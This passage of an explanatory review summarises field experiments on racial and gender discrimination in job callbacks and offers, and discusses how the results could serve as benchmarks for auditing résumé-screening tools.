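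Customer contact is the job characteristic that comes up most often. Nunley and colleagues found larger racial gaps in customer-facing jobs, and Kline and colleagues found them both in jobs that involve customers and in jobs that require manual skills. Employers might expect customers to be prejudiced, or might use them as an excuse. But the pattern among large employers came mostly from differences between industries. Companies in customer-facing industries had larger gaps in all their jobs, including those with little customer contact.

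Racial gaps in callbacks varied about as much between job titles as between industries, but the researchers found no detectable variation between titles once they accounted for which company was hiring. A gap that appears to be specific to an occupation may therefore be due to the companies that hire for it. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs with simple applications, so differences could be larger across a wider range of jobs.

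### Management jobs and office jobs

In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of employers. In the spring and summer of 2016 and 2017, they sent four résumés from fictitious new graduates to each of 9,220 job ads posted by 4,969 firms, for a total of 36,880 applications. The jobs were in banking, finance, insurance, marketing, customer service and account management. Software used each ad's title and text to assign it to one of 175 occupations.

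The table shows each group's callback rate minus that of White men, in percentage points. The figures come from the July 2026 revision and differ from those in the April draft. Asterisks mark gaps that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Group | All jobs | Management | Business and finance | Sales | Office support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | −2.1* | −5.1* | −0.9 | −2.3* | −1.7* |
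| Black women | −1.4* | −4.6* | +0.3 | −1.6 | −2.2* |
| Hispanic men | −0.6 | −4.0* | −1.5* | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| Hispanic women | +0.4 | −2.2 | −0.2 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| White women | −0.4 | −3.3* | −0.6 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| Callback rate, all applicants | 15% | 12% | 5% | 25% | 10% |

"Management" here means jobs such as marketing manager or sales manager that were open to new graduates, not executive posts. In these jobs, a Black man had to send about seven applications to get as many callbacks as a White man got from five. The gap between Black and White men was three times as large as in office support. Employers in the two fields called back similar shares of applicants, so base rates can't explain the difference. White women also got fewer callbacks than White men in management, so race alone doesn't account for the pattern.

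In the table, the gap for Black men is larger in sales than in business and finance when measured in percentage points, but only about half as large as a share of the overall callback rate, because sales employers called back five times as many applicants. The difference between the gaps of 5.1 points in management and 2.3 points in sales is not statistically significant, even though the experiment was more than seven times the size of Bertrand and Mullainathan's. Only 3,488 applications went to management jobs, or about 580 for each of the six groups.

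A simulation by Braun and colleagues also shows how much data such comparisons need. They gave one group in one type of job a callback rate of 22.5% and everyone else 15%. In 92% of simulated runs, an experiment the size of theirs detected that something varied between jobs. But the simulated gap of 7.5 points was larger than any they found in their real data. The same kind of test on the real data did find strong evidence that gaps varied across the four fields.

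The experiment used only two names for each group, such as Darius Jackson and Xavier Washington for Black men, so an unusual reaction to one name could affect a group's results. This would matter less when comparing jobs, because the experiment used the same names for every job.

### Jobs that leave more to the recruiter's judgment

Braun and colleagues propose that gaps are larger where recruiters rely more on their own judgment. A recruiter can check whether an applicant for a clerical job has passed a typing test, but has to guess from a résumé whether someone can lead a team. The researchers summarise this with a discretion index:

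$$E = \frac{B}{B+P}$$

$B$ measures how much analytical and interpersonal work an occupation involves, and $P$ measures how much routine mental work it involves. Both come from a US government database of what people do in each occupation. When $E$ is high, a recruiter probably has to rely on judgment.

In their model, recruiters judge minority applicants less accurately than White men, perhaps because they pay less attention or know less about the applicants' backgrounds. If the variance of the errors is $B$ for White men and $B(1+\Delta)$ for a minority group, the overall assessment of minority applicants has an extra variance of

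$$E^2 B \Delta$$

The extra noise in recruiters' impressions of minority applicants is larger where judgment counts for more. A good impression is weaker evidence of ability when impressions are unreliable, so fewer minority applicants clear a high bar even if they are just as able. This result assumes that recruiters still rely on unreliable judgments. If recruiters gave these judgments less weight, as an ideal statistician would, the pattern would weaken or even reverse. The evidence offered for this assumption is that managers who overrule hiring tests make worse choices.

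Braun and colleagues also sorted the ads into four clusters by the kind of work involved. Two clusters required similar amounts of analysis but differed in how routine the work was. Black men's callback rate was 3.6 points lower than White men's in the less routine cluster and 0.9 points lower in the more routine one, where the difference was not significant. The researchers read this as support for their theory, but that is doubtful because White men's callback rate was also much lower in the more routine cluster, at 2.2% compared with 8.6%. The gap was therefore about 40% of White men's rate in both. With so few callbacks in the more routine jobs, the data can't show whether employers there treated Black men more equally or just rejected nearly everyone.

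### What happened when chance assigned the credentials

The better evidence comes from credentials that Braun and colleagues added to résumés at random. If discretion is the problem, hard evidence of ability should help applicants who are not White men catch up, but only in jobs where recruiters rely on such evidence. The researchers split the ads at the median of the discretion index. White men's callback rate was 14.9% in both halves, so this comparison avoids the trouble with the clusters.

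The table shows, in percentage points, how much each credential raised the callback rate overall and how much it narrowed the gap between White men and the other five groups combined. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Credential | Effect on callbacks | Narrowing in low-discretion jobs | Narrowing in high-discretion jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internship in sales or client work | +1.1* | 4.1* | −0.1 |
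| Programming and data analysis | +1.0* | 3.7* | −0.2 |
| Study abroad | +0.8* | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Internship in research or data | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Minor in mathematics | −0.1 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Grade average listed | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.6 |

An internship with clients, or skills in programming and data analysis, narrowed the gap by about four points in low-discretion jobs and made no difference in high-discretion jobs. Study abroad, by contrast, raised callbacks without narrowing the gap. The researchers suggest that employers take it as a sign of family money rather than competence, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

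The estimated effects are also probably too large, even if their direction is right. Braun and colleagues put the gap in low-discretion jobs at about two points, presumably for applicants without these credentials, since the average gap across all jobs and applicants was only about 0.8. Narrowing a two-point gap by four points would reverse it, but their theory allows a credential only to close the gap. The margins of error are wide enough that the true effect could be to close the gap without reversing it.

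The researchers randomly assigned names and credentials to applicants for the same job, so the gap that Black men faced in management jobs is an effect of their names, and the narrowing in low-discretion jobs is an effect of the credentials. But they could not randomly assign how much discretion a job involved, so the contrast between the two kinds of job could come from other differences between them. For example, high-discretion jobs pay more and employ more graduates. When Braun and colleagues controlled for pay, education and training, the link between discretion and the gap became slightly stronger, which counts against those factors as the explanation but leaves others open.

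The experiment also allowed fewer independent comparisons between jobs than its size suggests. The discretion index has one value per occupation, and five occupations supplied about half of the variation used in the comparison. The researchers calculated that their 175 occupations carried about as much information on this question as 11 equally informative ones would. In a test that allows for this, chance alone would produce a link between discretion and the callback gap as strong as the observed one about 15% of the time. The evidence for the contrast in the effect of credentials is somewhat stronger, since chance would produce one that large about 8% of the time.

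The wording of the ads suggests the same pattern. About 29% of the ads mentioned a test, licence, background check or other formal requirement, and gaps were smaller in occupations where such mentions were more common. This evidence is even weaker, because it depends mainly on about four occupations' worth of information.

The two large experiments differ on whether the job or the company matters more. Kline and colleagues could compare different jobs at the same company, and found that the company explained the differences. Braun and colleagues mostly could not, because 71% of their firms had only one ad in the experiment, so some of their management gap may reflect the kind of firm that hires new graduates into management. But the jobs they studied also included more analytical and managerial work, where differences between occupations may be larger. At the large employers, centralised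 hiring was linked to smaller gaps, which also fits the idea that discretion matters, though neither team assigned discretion at random.

A benchmark seems worth matching to both the employer's industry and the kind of job, where the data allow it. A tool for screening marketing managers might have a three-point gap against Black men and still treat them more equally than the employers in this experiment did. The same gap in a tool for office support jobs would be worse than those employers' gap, if callback rates were similar.

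Braun and colleagues expect screening software to narrow callback gaps where it replaces subjective reading of résumés, and to have less effect in jobs where hiring still depends on judgment. Their experiment can't test this because they sent the applications in 2016 and 2017, before such software was widespread. The prediction also depends on the software applying fixed criteria equally to everyone. A language model asked for its overall impression of a candidate may work more like a recruiter's judgment than like a typing test.

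## Whether gaps shrink where the workforce resembles the population

Callback gaps may also depend on who does a job. One hypothesis is that employers discriminate little where an occupation's workers resemble the population, and more where one group is scarce. If so, a company could get a rough benchmark for a screening tool just by looking up who works in the occupation.

The evidence only partly supports the idea that gaps shrink where the workforce resembles the population. Employers tend to favour men in mostly male occupations and women in mostly female ones, and the average gender gap is small near an even split. But individual occupations vary widely around that average, so a balanced workforce does not reliably indicate how employers in a given occupation treat applicants. No American experiment appears to have tested the idea for race by occupation. The closest evidence compares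 neighbourhoods, and employers did not reliably treat applicants equally where the neighbourhood's racial makeup matched that of the wider population.

### The gender gradient

In the earliest experiment that Galos and Coppock found, researchers applied for 991 jobs in Victoria, Australia, and women's callback rate was 2.4 percentage points lower than men's. Later experiments found gaps in both directions. Employers favoured women in 37 of the 57 experiments whose data Galos and Coppock could obtain or reconstruct. The average gap was 1.2 percentage points in favour of women, with a standard error of 0.4, but that average depends on which jobs researchers chose. It would probably be higher with more experiments on nurses and lower with more on mechanics.

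Galos and Coppock therefore compared occupations instead of whole experiments.

1. They split each experiment by occupation and subtracted men's callback rate from women's in each one. This gave them 298 estimates.
2. They looked up the share of women among the occupation's workers in the country and year of the experiment, using figures from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. Where a figure was missing, they used one from another year or an average for the occupation.
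3. They fitted a straight line through the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

The result was

$$\text{gap} = -3.02 + 8.15\,w$$

where the gap is women's callback rate minus men's, in percentage points, and $w$ is the share of women in the occupation, from 0 to 1. The line predicts a gap of 3.02 points against women in an all-male occupation and 5.13 points in their favour in an all-female one. The difference between the two, 8.15 points, is the gender gradient, and its standard error is 1.50.

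The line crosses zero at $3.02/8.15 = 0.37$, so the average gap disappears when 37% of workers are women. At 50%, the line predicts a gap of about 1.1 points in favour of women. This is probably not just noise, because the line predicts the overall average gap of 1.2 points at about 52% women, and that average is three standard errors from zero. The predicted gap against men in an occupation with 74% women is as large as the predicted gap against women in an all-male one. The true relationship may be curved, though, so 37% is only approximate.

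The gradient itself looks reliable. It stayed between 7.5 and 8.7 points when Galos and Coppock allowed for differences between countries, years or experiments. The comparison within experiments is especially useful because it removes overall differences between research teams' results. Most single experiments are too small to detect the gradient, which was statistically significant in only seven of the 37 where Galos and Coppock could estimate it separately.

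### A poor guide to any one occupation

Galos and Coppock's model allows the true gap in each occupation to differ from the line:

$$y_i \sim N(\alpha + \beta x_i,\ \tau^2 + \xi_i^2)$$

Here $y_i$ is the measured gap, $x_i$ is the share of women, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the line's intercept and slope. The variance combines sampling error, $\xi_i^2$, with the variance of the true gaps around the line, $\tau^2$. They estimated $\tau^2$ at 12.57, a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the true gaps follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie within 6.9 points of the line.

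The table shows what this implies for occupations with different shares of women. It somewhat understates the uncertainty because it treats the line itself as exact.

| Women in the occupation | Predicted gap (women minus men) | Range holding 95% of true gaps | Chance that employers favour women | Average size of gap, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3.0 | −10.0 to +3.9 | 20% | 3.8 points |
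| 37% | 0.0 | −6.9 to +6.9 | 50% | 2.8 points |
| 50% | +1.1 | −5.9 to +8.0 | 62% | 3.0 points |
| 100% | +5.1 | −1.8 to +12.1 | 93% | 5.4 points |

The last column shows that the average size of the gap, whichever sex it favours, is about 3 points in balanced occupations, compared with 3.8 in all-male ones. This is the most direct test of whether a representative workforce goes with equal treatment, and if it did, the figure for balanced occupations would be close to zero. Employers in these occupations still discriminate, but some favour women and others favour men, so much of the bias cancels out when gaps in opposite directions are averaged.

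Some of this scatter comes from differences between the experiments, such as their countries and base rates, rather than between occupations. But when Galos and Coppock allowed for differences between experiments, the variance fell only to 8.89, a standard deviation of 3.0 points. Their categories were also broad, so a single figure for the share of women may cover quite different jobs. This kind of error would tend to make the measured gradient too shallow.

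The share of women in an occupation probably explains about a quarter of the true variation in gender gaps. This estimate assumes that the share varied as much across these occupations as it did in a set of American experiments, where its standard deviation was 24 percentage points. The gradient would then account for a variance of $(8.15 \times 0.24)^2 \approx 3.8$, with 12.57 left unexplained.

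For the company whose tool favours men by two percentage points, the line gives only a starting guess. It predicts that gap for an occupation with one woman for every seven men. In a balanced occupation, the same tool would be about three points away from the average employer and biased in the opposite direction. But many employers in balanced occupations probably favour men by more than two points. If there are enough experiments on the particular occupation, they would make a better benchmark than the line.

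### The American experiments

Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, ran a similar analysis on the United States alone. They pooled 37 correspondence experiments, some of them unpublished, with 243,202 applications in total. Men got about 5% fewer callbacks than women overall, a difference that could be due to chance. In 85 estimates for particular occupations, taken from 23 of the experiments, the share of women in the occupation predicted the callback ratio, but the skill required, the hourly wage and the occupation's prestige did not.

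This agrees with the international result. Galos and Coppock measured gaps in percentage points, so their gradient could have come partly from differences in base rates. Park and Oh used ratios and still found that women did relatively better where more of the workers were women, which counts against that explanation. However, the two analyses aren't fully independent, because they probably share many American experiments.

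The American evidence is stronger for mostly female jobs than for mostly male ones. The table shows some of Park and Oh's results, converted to women's callback rate divided by men's.

| Occupation | Callback ratio (women to men) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 2.14 | 1.49 to 3.06 |
| Administrative | 1.36 | 1.14 to 1.65 |
| Retail | 1.08 | 1.02 to 1.15 |
| Information technology | 1.05 | 0.92 to 1.21 |
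| Management | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.17 |
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.73 to 1.13 |
| Engineer | 0.63 | 0.34 to 1.19 |
| Lawyer | 0.57 | 0.25 to 1.32 |

Nurses and administrative staff fit the pattern well. The estimates for engineers and lawyers also fit it, but their intervals are wide enough to include a preference for women. Park and Oh's estimates favoured men in seven of 27 occupations, but none of the seven is statistically distinguishable from equal treatment. Teaching and information technology go slightly against the pattern, since most American teachers are women and most people in information technology are men, though chance could explain both. The extreme ratios are probably exaggerated, because once Park and Oh allowed for sampling error, the true ratios typically differed from the average by only about 7%.

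Results can also differ within an occupation. Park and Oh found almost no gender gap in management, but Braun and colleagues found that White women were at a disadvantage in the management jobs they tested.

Galos and Coppock argue that the gradient hurts women's earnings, because mostly male occupations tend to pay more. They wanted to test whether employers favoured men more in better-paid work but lacked the wage data. Park and Oh had wage data for the American experiments and found no clear link between an occupation's pay and its gender gap, whether or not they adjusted for the share of women in it. Women may still earn less if they are shut out of well-paid male occupations.

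The two analyses also differ on race. Park and Oh found the gradient among White applicants but not clearly among Black ones. In mostly female jobs, White women got more callbacks than White men, while Black women had no comparable advantage over Black men. This difference between the races was statistically significant. Galos and Coppock estimated a larger gradient for minority applicants (9.1 points) than for majority applicants (5.7 points), but the difference could easily be chance. Their minority group covers many countries and includes, for example, people of Moroccan descent in the Netherlands, so Park and Oh's result is more relevant to Black applicants in the United States. However, Park and Oh warn that they have too little data on Black applicants for a firm conclusion.

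A company should therefore be careful about applying a single gender benchmark to applicants of all races. An advantage for women in administrative jobs may mostly be an advantage for White women, so a tool that gave Black women the same advantage would differ from the employers in these experiments.

### Racial gaps and the neighbourhood

The best-known American evidence on racial composition concerns the employer's neighbourhood, not the occupation. *Employers' Neighborhoods and Racial Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2024) uses more than 15,000 applications that the researchers had sent in Black-named and White-named pairs to employers in New Jersey and New York City. All the fictitious applicants were men in their early twenties, and most of the jobs were in restaurants and shops. For each employer, the researchers looked up the share of Black residents in the surrounding census area.

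In neighbourhoods with no Black residents, their line predicts a callback gap of 3.4 percentage points in favour of White applicants. In neighbourhoods where every resident is Black, it predicts 2.7 points in favour of Black applicants. If $b$ is the Black share of residents, from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{gap in favour of White applicants} = 3.4 - 6.1\,b$$

The line predicts no gap when 56% of residents are Black ($3.4/6.1 = 0.56$). The Black share of the population was far lower, at about 13% in New Jersey and 25% in New York City. At those shares, the line predicts gaps of 2.6 and 1.9 points in favour of White applicants.

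The single line hides a large difference between New Jersey and New York City. In an earlier draft, *Do Employers’ Neighborhoods Predict Racial Discrimination?* (Agan and Starr, 2020), the researchers fitted a separate line for each and calculated what would happen if every neighbourhood had the same Black share as the state or city around it. White applicants would get 37% more callbacks than Black applicants in New Jersey but only 2% more in New York City. The population-match idea therefore roughly holds in New York City but fails badly in New Jersey. Nothing the researchers had measured explained the difference, and they suggest that some policy in New York might be responsible.

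The predicted Black advantage is also less certain than the White one, because few of the employers were in mostly Black neighbourhoods. Half were in areas less than about 5% Black, and only a tenth were in areas more than 46% Black. In mostly Black neighbourhoods, Black applicants got 6% more callbacks than White applicants. But according to the draft's line, their advantage is statistically significant only where more than 80% of residents are Black.

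The relationship remained after several checks. When Agan and Starr compared branches of the same chain, the difference between entirely non-Black and entirely Black neighbourhoods grew from 5.9 points to 7.1, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from prejudiced companies choosing to open in White neighbourhoods. Adjusting for income, politics, crime and the applicants' home neighbourhoods changed the result little.

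Other experiments do not show the same pattern. Bertrand and Mullainathan found only a small and statistically insignificant link between the racial gap and the Black share of the employer's postal area, though the jobs in their experiment didn't particularly serve local customers. In the experiment with 108 large employers, researchers detected no link between the racial gap and the race of people working in the same county or city block. The block comparison is closer to a test of the workforce itself, because where the researchers had workplace records, the Black share of workers on the block correlated strongly (0.79) with the Black share at the workplace. But they had block data for only about half of the establishments, so they could have missed a modest relationship.

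### Racial gaps and the occupation

No correspondence experiment appears to have tested whether American employers' racial callback gaps vary with the racial composition of the occupation. The closest evidence comes from Braun and colleagues, who found their largest gaps in jobs that leave more to the recruiter's judgment. In census data on mid-career workers with degrees, Black men are 9.5 percentage points less likely than White men to hold such jobs. The difference is 7.7 points among those who studied the same subjects as the fictitious applicants. Black men are therefore scarcer in the jobs where the gaps are larger, but this compares only two broad kinds of job and doesn't show that the gap changes with the Black share of workers across occupations.

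The nearest direct test is *The making of ethnic segregation in the labor market* (Bursell and Bygren, 2023). It analysed 7,051 applications sent in Sweden between 2013 and 2019, under Swedish or foreign-sounding names, for jobs in 15 occupations. Discrimination against foreign names was common in occupations where most workers were born in Sweden. It was less common in occupations with a larger share of foreign-born workers, and low or absent in those with the most immigrants.

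This resembles the gender gradient, but it gives little support to the population-match idea. About 20% of people in Sweden were born abroad, and discrimination was closest to zero in occupations where immigrants were heavily over-represented. The pattern also held only for men with foreign names, not for women. With just 15 occupations, a few unusual ones could strongly affect the result.

The Swedish finding may not apply to Black Americans. Immigrants to Sweden and their children face different stereotypes, and an employer may doubt a foreign qualification or an applicant's Swedish. An auditor who wants an American racial benchmark for a particular occupation should use experiments on similar jobs and employers, because researchers haven't yet measured a racial gradient.

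### Prediction and cause

A workforce's composition can predict hiring bias without causing it. Suppose employers in a trade have long believed that women can't do the work. That belief has kept the workforce mostly male, and it also leads them to reject women who apply today. Galos and Coppock interpret their gradient this way, as a sign that the forces that shaped the existing workforce still affect new applicants.

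The type of work could also affect both who holds a job and which applicants employers favour. The large employers were more likely to favour women for jobs that involved customers or social interaction, and tended to favour men for jobs that required manual skills. If women are also more common in jobs that involve customers, some of the gradient may be due to the tasks rather than the makeup of the workforce.

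Composition could still have its own effect. Bursell and Bygren describe how working alongside immigrants might make employers less reluctant to hire them, and how immigrants who become managers can influence hiring. To test this, researchers would need something that changed the workforce without changing employers' attitudes or the work, and such cases are rare. Agan and Starr face the same problem, because they could randomly assign names to applicants but not residents to neighbourhoods. They think a causal effect is likely because the relationship survived so many checks, but they don't claim to have proved it.

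A benchmark needs only a reliable prediction, so this uncertainty matters little when an auditor compares a tool with today's employers. It matters more to a company that hopes to reduce bias by recruiting a more balanced workforce, because none of these experiments shows that doing so would shrink the callback gap.

### Three explanations for the pattern

Researchers usually explain such patterns by in-group preference, stereotyping or statistical discrimination.

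Hiring managers may favour their own group, or cater to staff and customers who favour theirs. This in-group preference fits Agan and Starr's results well, since it predicts that the racial gap should reverse in Black neighbourhoods. It also has some support in gender, as Agan and Starr cite a Swedish experiment in which women had an advantage at firms with female recruiters or mostly female staff. But it can't explain every gap, because Galos and Coppock cite an experiment in which science professors of both sexes rated men as more competent and hireable than equally qualified women.

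Stereotyping means judging applicants by false or exaggerated beliefs about their group. The best evidence for it comes from "ban the box" laws, which stop employers asking about criminal records on application forms. After these laws took effect in New Jersey and New York City, the racial gap grew by an estimated 6.8 percentage points at affected employers in neighbourhoods less than about 5% Black, relative to employers that had never asked. It hardly changed in neighbourhoods with a larger Black share. Once employers in the neighbourhoods with few Black residents could no longer check, they seem to have assumed that Black applicants had criminal records. In their earlier work on the same experiment, Agan and Starr calculated that employers' assumptions greatly exaggerated the real racial difference in conviction rates.

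But assumptions about crime explain only part of the neighbourhood pattern. Among employers that asked about criminal records, the gap differed by 6.5 points between entirely non-Black and entirely Black neighbourhoods, compared with 7.7 points among those that didn't ask. The 6.5-point estimate is too imprecise to be statistically significant by itself, but there is no sign that the pattern disappears when employers know about applicants' records.

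Statistical discrimination, the use of accurate group averages to fill in what an application leaves out, explains the neighbourhood results poorly. Agan and Starr sent applications from equally qualified Black and White applicants to branches of the same chain. These branches need much the same things from their workers, so it is hard to see why race would be a useful sign of productivity in one branch and not in another a few miles away. Differences between the applicants' home neighbourhoods might have given employers a reason, but adjusting for these did not weaken the pattern.

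Statistical discrimination is harder to rule out for gender, because occupations differ in the work involved as well as in who does it. An employer might believe that women leave a certain job sooner than men, and a résumé might not contain enough information to change that belief. Researchers who record only callbacks can't tell whether an employer is acting on an accurate belief, a stereotype, or a preference for men.

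## What a callback gap leaves out of the real labour-market gap

In a correspondence experiment, researchers choose the vacancies, write the résumés and don't attend interviews, so they observe only whether employers call back. They don't see which jobs real people apply for, who gets an offer or what the job pays, and differences between groups in any of these can widen or narrow the labour-market gap.

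### Where people apply

In the New Jersey and New York City experiment, each pair of Black and White applicants applied to the same employer from similar addresses nearby. Real job seekers also tend to apply close to home, but Black and White residents often live in different places. In their 2020 draft, Agan and Starr used simulations to estimate how much this difference in location matters. They reweighted their data so that applicants' homes matched where Black and White people actually live, and used rush-hour travel times to define which jobs each applicant might seek.

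In the New York City simulations, White job seekers got between 68% and 190% more callbacks than equally qualified Black ones, depending on the assumptions. Every version produced a far larger disparity than the experiment, where Black and White applicants applied to the same jobs. Much of the disparity therefore comes from where the jobs are. White neighbourhoods had far more of the vacancies, and employers there called back more applicants overall.

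In New Jersey, the results depended on how the researchers assumed people search for jobs. White neighbourhoods had more jobs in them, but Black neighbourhoods were in denser areas and may have had more jobs within reach. All these figures are projections for young men seeking mostly restaurant and shop work, and the researchers did not observe real residents' applications. Still, distance from jobs could produce a large disparity even if no employer were biased. A screening tool with no callback gap would not reduce that disparity, because it screens only the applications employers receive.

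### What employers read into a name

Researchers who signal race with names rely on employers to recognise the signal. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) counted 89 correspondence experiments that had used names this way in employment, housing and other areas. Fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names.

Gaddis ran such a test with 7,881 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person saw 20 first names, with or without last names, and typed the race or ethnicity they associated with each. The first names came from New York State birth records, which also listed the mothers' education. The table shows how often people identified the 80 Black first names as Black.

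| Black first names | Identified as Black |
|---|---|
| With a Black last name | 82.5% |
| With no last name | 75.0% |
| With a White last name | 66.5% |
| Quarter of names with the least educated mothers | 91.8% |
| Middle half | 76.8% |
| Quarter of names with the most educated mothers | 59.5% |

When employers don't recognise a name as Black, the measured gap is too small. Suppose employers call back applicants they believe are Black 4 percentage points less often, and treat everyone else as White. An experiment using names that 91.8% of people recognised as Black would find a gap of about 3.7 points, while one using names that 59.5% recognised would find about 2.4. Recruiters may recognise names more or less often than Gaddis's respondents, who knew that the question was about race.

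Choosing only the names that people most readily recognise as Black creates another problem, because these names tend to come from less educated mothers. In the birth records, about 92% of children named DaQuan had Black mothers, and the share was about the same for Jabari. But only 13% of DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 57% of Jabaris' mothers. A researcher who picks DaQuan for a clear racial signal may also be signalling a poorer background. Gaddis didn't ask about class, so we can't tell from the survey whether people infer it from the names.

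Neither Bertrand and Mullainathan nor Kline and colleagues found much sign in their callback data that employers were responding to class, which is fairly reassuring. However, both teams deliberately chose distinctive names, so their results are a weaker guide to names like Jabari.

The choice of names may already have affected published results. Gaddis describes three experiments on how employers treat degrees from for-profit colleges, which had quite different findings on race even though they ran at about the same time and in many of the same cities. The one that found no racial discrimination gave its Black applicants generic or White first names and Black last names. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the names are only a possible explanation. An audit of a screening tool should preferably use the same names as its human benchmark, so that a difference in names can't be mistaken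 for a difference in bias.

Most Black applicants don't have a distinctively Black name. Only 18.9% of Black children born in New York State between 1994 and 2012 had a first name that Black mothers gave more often than White mothers did. An employer who can't tell an applicant's race from the résumé may learn it only at the interview.

### When one group's unseen qualities vary more

The economists Heckman and Siegelman raised a more fundamental objection in 1993, which *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) explains and tries to answer. An employer has to guess at whatever a résumé leaves out, such as how reliable someone is. If employers believe that these qualities are equally good on average in two groups but vary more in one, they may treat identical résumés differently even without prejudice against either group.

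An applicant with a weak résumé is worth interviewing only if their unseen qualities are exceptionally good, and the more varied group has more people like that. It also has more people with exceptionally poor unseen qualities, who are the only bad choices among applicants with strong résumés. The table applies the threshold model to two groups whose unseen qualities have standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, with the employer using the same bar for both.

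| Résumé | Callback rate, less varied group | Callback rate, more varied group | Callback gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 below the bar | 9.7% | 14.9% | 5.2 points in favour of the more varied group |
| At the bar | 50.0% | 50.0% | None |
| 0.5 above the bar | 69.1% | 65.5% | 3.6 points in favour of the less varied group |

The same employer beliefs produce callback gaps in opposite directions, depending on how strong the researchers' résumés are for the vacancy. Researchers usually can't judge that strength because they don't see the other applicants.

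Let $q$ be the quality of the résumé, $t$ the bar, and $\delta$ the amount by which employers mark down Black applicants. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of Black applicants' unseen qualities, with that of White applicants set to 1. The callback rates are then

$$p_W = \Phi(q-t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_B = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q-t-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

The two callback rates alone can't determine the bias, $\delta$, because $q-t$ and $\sigma$ are also unknown. In the newspaper experiment, the rates were 9.65% and 6.45%. If the two groups vary equally ($\sigma = 1$), $\delta$ is 0.22, the shift calculated earlier. If $\sigma$ is 1.25, $\delta$ is 0.60, so the callback gap leaves out most of the bias. If $\sigma$ is 0.86, $\delta$ is zero, and the whole gap appears without any marking down. A $\sigma$ of about 0.91 would be enough to produce the gap at the large employers without any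 marking down.

### Neumark's correction

Neumark gets a third piece of information from credentials. If employers think one group's unseen qualities vary more, a given credential is weaker evidence that an applicant from that group will pass the bar. A credential that raises the term inside $\Phi$ by $\beta$ for White applicants raises it by only $\beta/\sigma$ for Black applicants. If those increases are 0.30 and 0.24, then $\sigma$ is $0.30/0.24 = 1.25$, and $\delta$ can be calculated from the callback rates.

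Neumark applied this to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, where credentials had helped White applicants more. The estimates of $\sigma$ ranged from 1.15 to 1.37, depending on the sample and the control variables. In an ordinary analysis, the estimated effect of a Black name was −3.0 percentage points. After the correction, the part due to marking down ranged from −5.4 to −8.6 points, but the greater variation in unseen qualities offset much of it. A drop of 8.6 points would exceed the average callback rate of 8%, so the estimate is better read as the slope of a curve than as a count of lost callbacks.

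These results suggest that the original experiment understated employers' bias against Black applicants, but they are very imprecise. The standard errors are about 4 points, compared with 0.6 or 0.7 in the ordinary analysis, and none of the estimates of $\sigma$ is statistically distinguishable from 1.

The correction also assumes that employers value a credential equally whoever holds it. If they discount a Black applicant's honours or work experience, that is discrimination, but the method will count it as greater variation in unseen qualities. Neumark partly tests this assumption by checking whether the ratio of the White effect to the Black effect is the same for every credential, as it should be if only the variation differs. The test didn't reject equal ratios, but it wouldn't do so either if employers discounted all of a Black applicant's credentials by the same proportion. In the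 case Neumark simulated, violating the assumption distorted the size of the estimated bias but not its direction.

In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) applied the correction to ten experiments that had the necessary data, six of them on jobs. In the job experiments, just over half of the estimates of discrimination fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. That weakens the case that all of these experiments found real bias. But an estimate can lose significance just because the correction makes it less precise, so these results aren't good evidence that employers treated the groups equally.

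Neumark argues that the part of a callback gap due to unequal variation is a product of the experiment's design, because real applicants' résumés range from weak to strong while fictitious ones cluster at one level. A company comparing a tool with its recruiters still has reason to care about the whole gap, since applicants rejected because of a belief about variation lose the interview too. But Neumark's argument means that the résumés used to audit a model should be about as strong for the job as those in the benchmark. Otherwise the tool and the recruiters could show gaps in opposite directions even if they judge applicants in the same way.

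### From interview to job offer

Most field experiments stop at the callback because going further means training testers and taking up hours of employers' time. *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination* (Quillian, Lee and Oliver, 2020) pooled all 12 available experiments on race or ethnicity that continued to the job offer, covering more than 13,000 applications. Majority-group applicants got 53% more callbacks than comparable minority applicants, and 145% more job offers.

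Suppose 1,000 minority applicants get 100 callbacks and 20 offers. At these ratios, 1,000 majority applicants would get 153 callbacks and 49 offers. Employers would make offers to 20% of the minority applicants they called back and 32% of the majority applicants they called back, a ratio of 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, slightly less than half of the gap in offers would arise before the callback.

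An earlier draft, *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers* (Quillian, Lee and Oliver, 2018), gives reasons why discrimination might fall or rise after the callback. It might fall because the most biased employers have already rejected the minority applicants, and because an interview gives the employer more information about each person. It might rise because meeting applicants makes their race clearer and may bring stereotypes to mind. The interviewer is also often not the person who read the résumés. In the published results, discrimination before the callback was only weakly correlated with discrimination after it (0.21), so a small callback gap is little evidence that interviews are fair.

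The choice of denominator can make discrimination appear to decline over the stages of hiring. In an example that Quillian and colleagues use to criticise an earlier analysis, 100 pairs of testers ask about jobs, and 40 pairs go on to send résumés. In 10 of these, the employer invites only the majority applicant to an interview. That is 10% of the original pairs but 25% of the pairs that sent résumés.

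The evidence on job offers is weaker than the evidence on callbacks because it comes from in-person audits, where testers may differ in ways that researchers can't control. The 12 experiments also cover several countries and minority groups, including people of South Asian and North African descent in Europe, so the 145% figure is not an estimate for Black Americans.

A tool that only screens résumés leaves the interviewer's bias in place. If it made callbacks equal and interviewers behaved as before, majority applicants would still get about 60% more offers. The difference could be larger, because minority applicants would now reach interviews with biased employers who used to reject them from their résumés.

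### Pay and the next application

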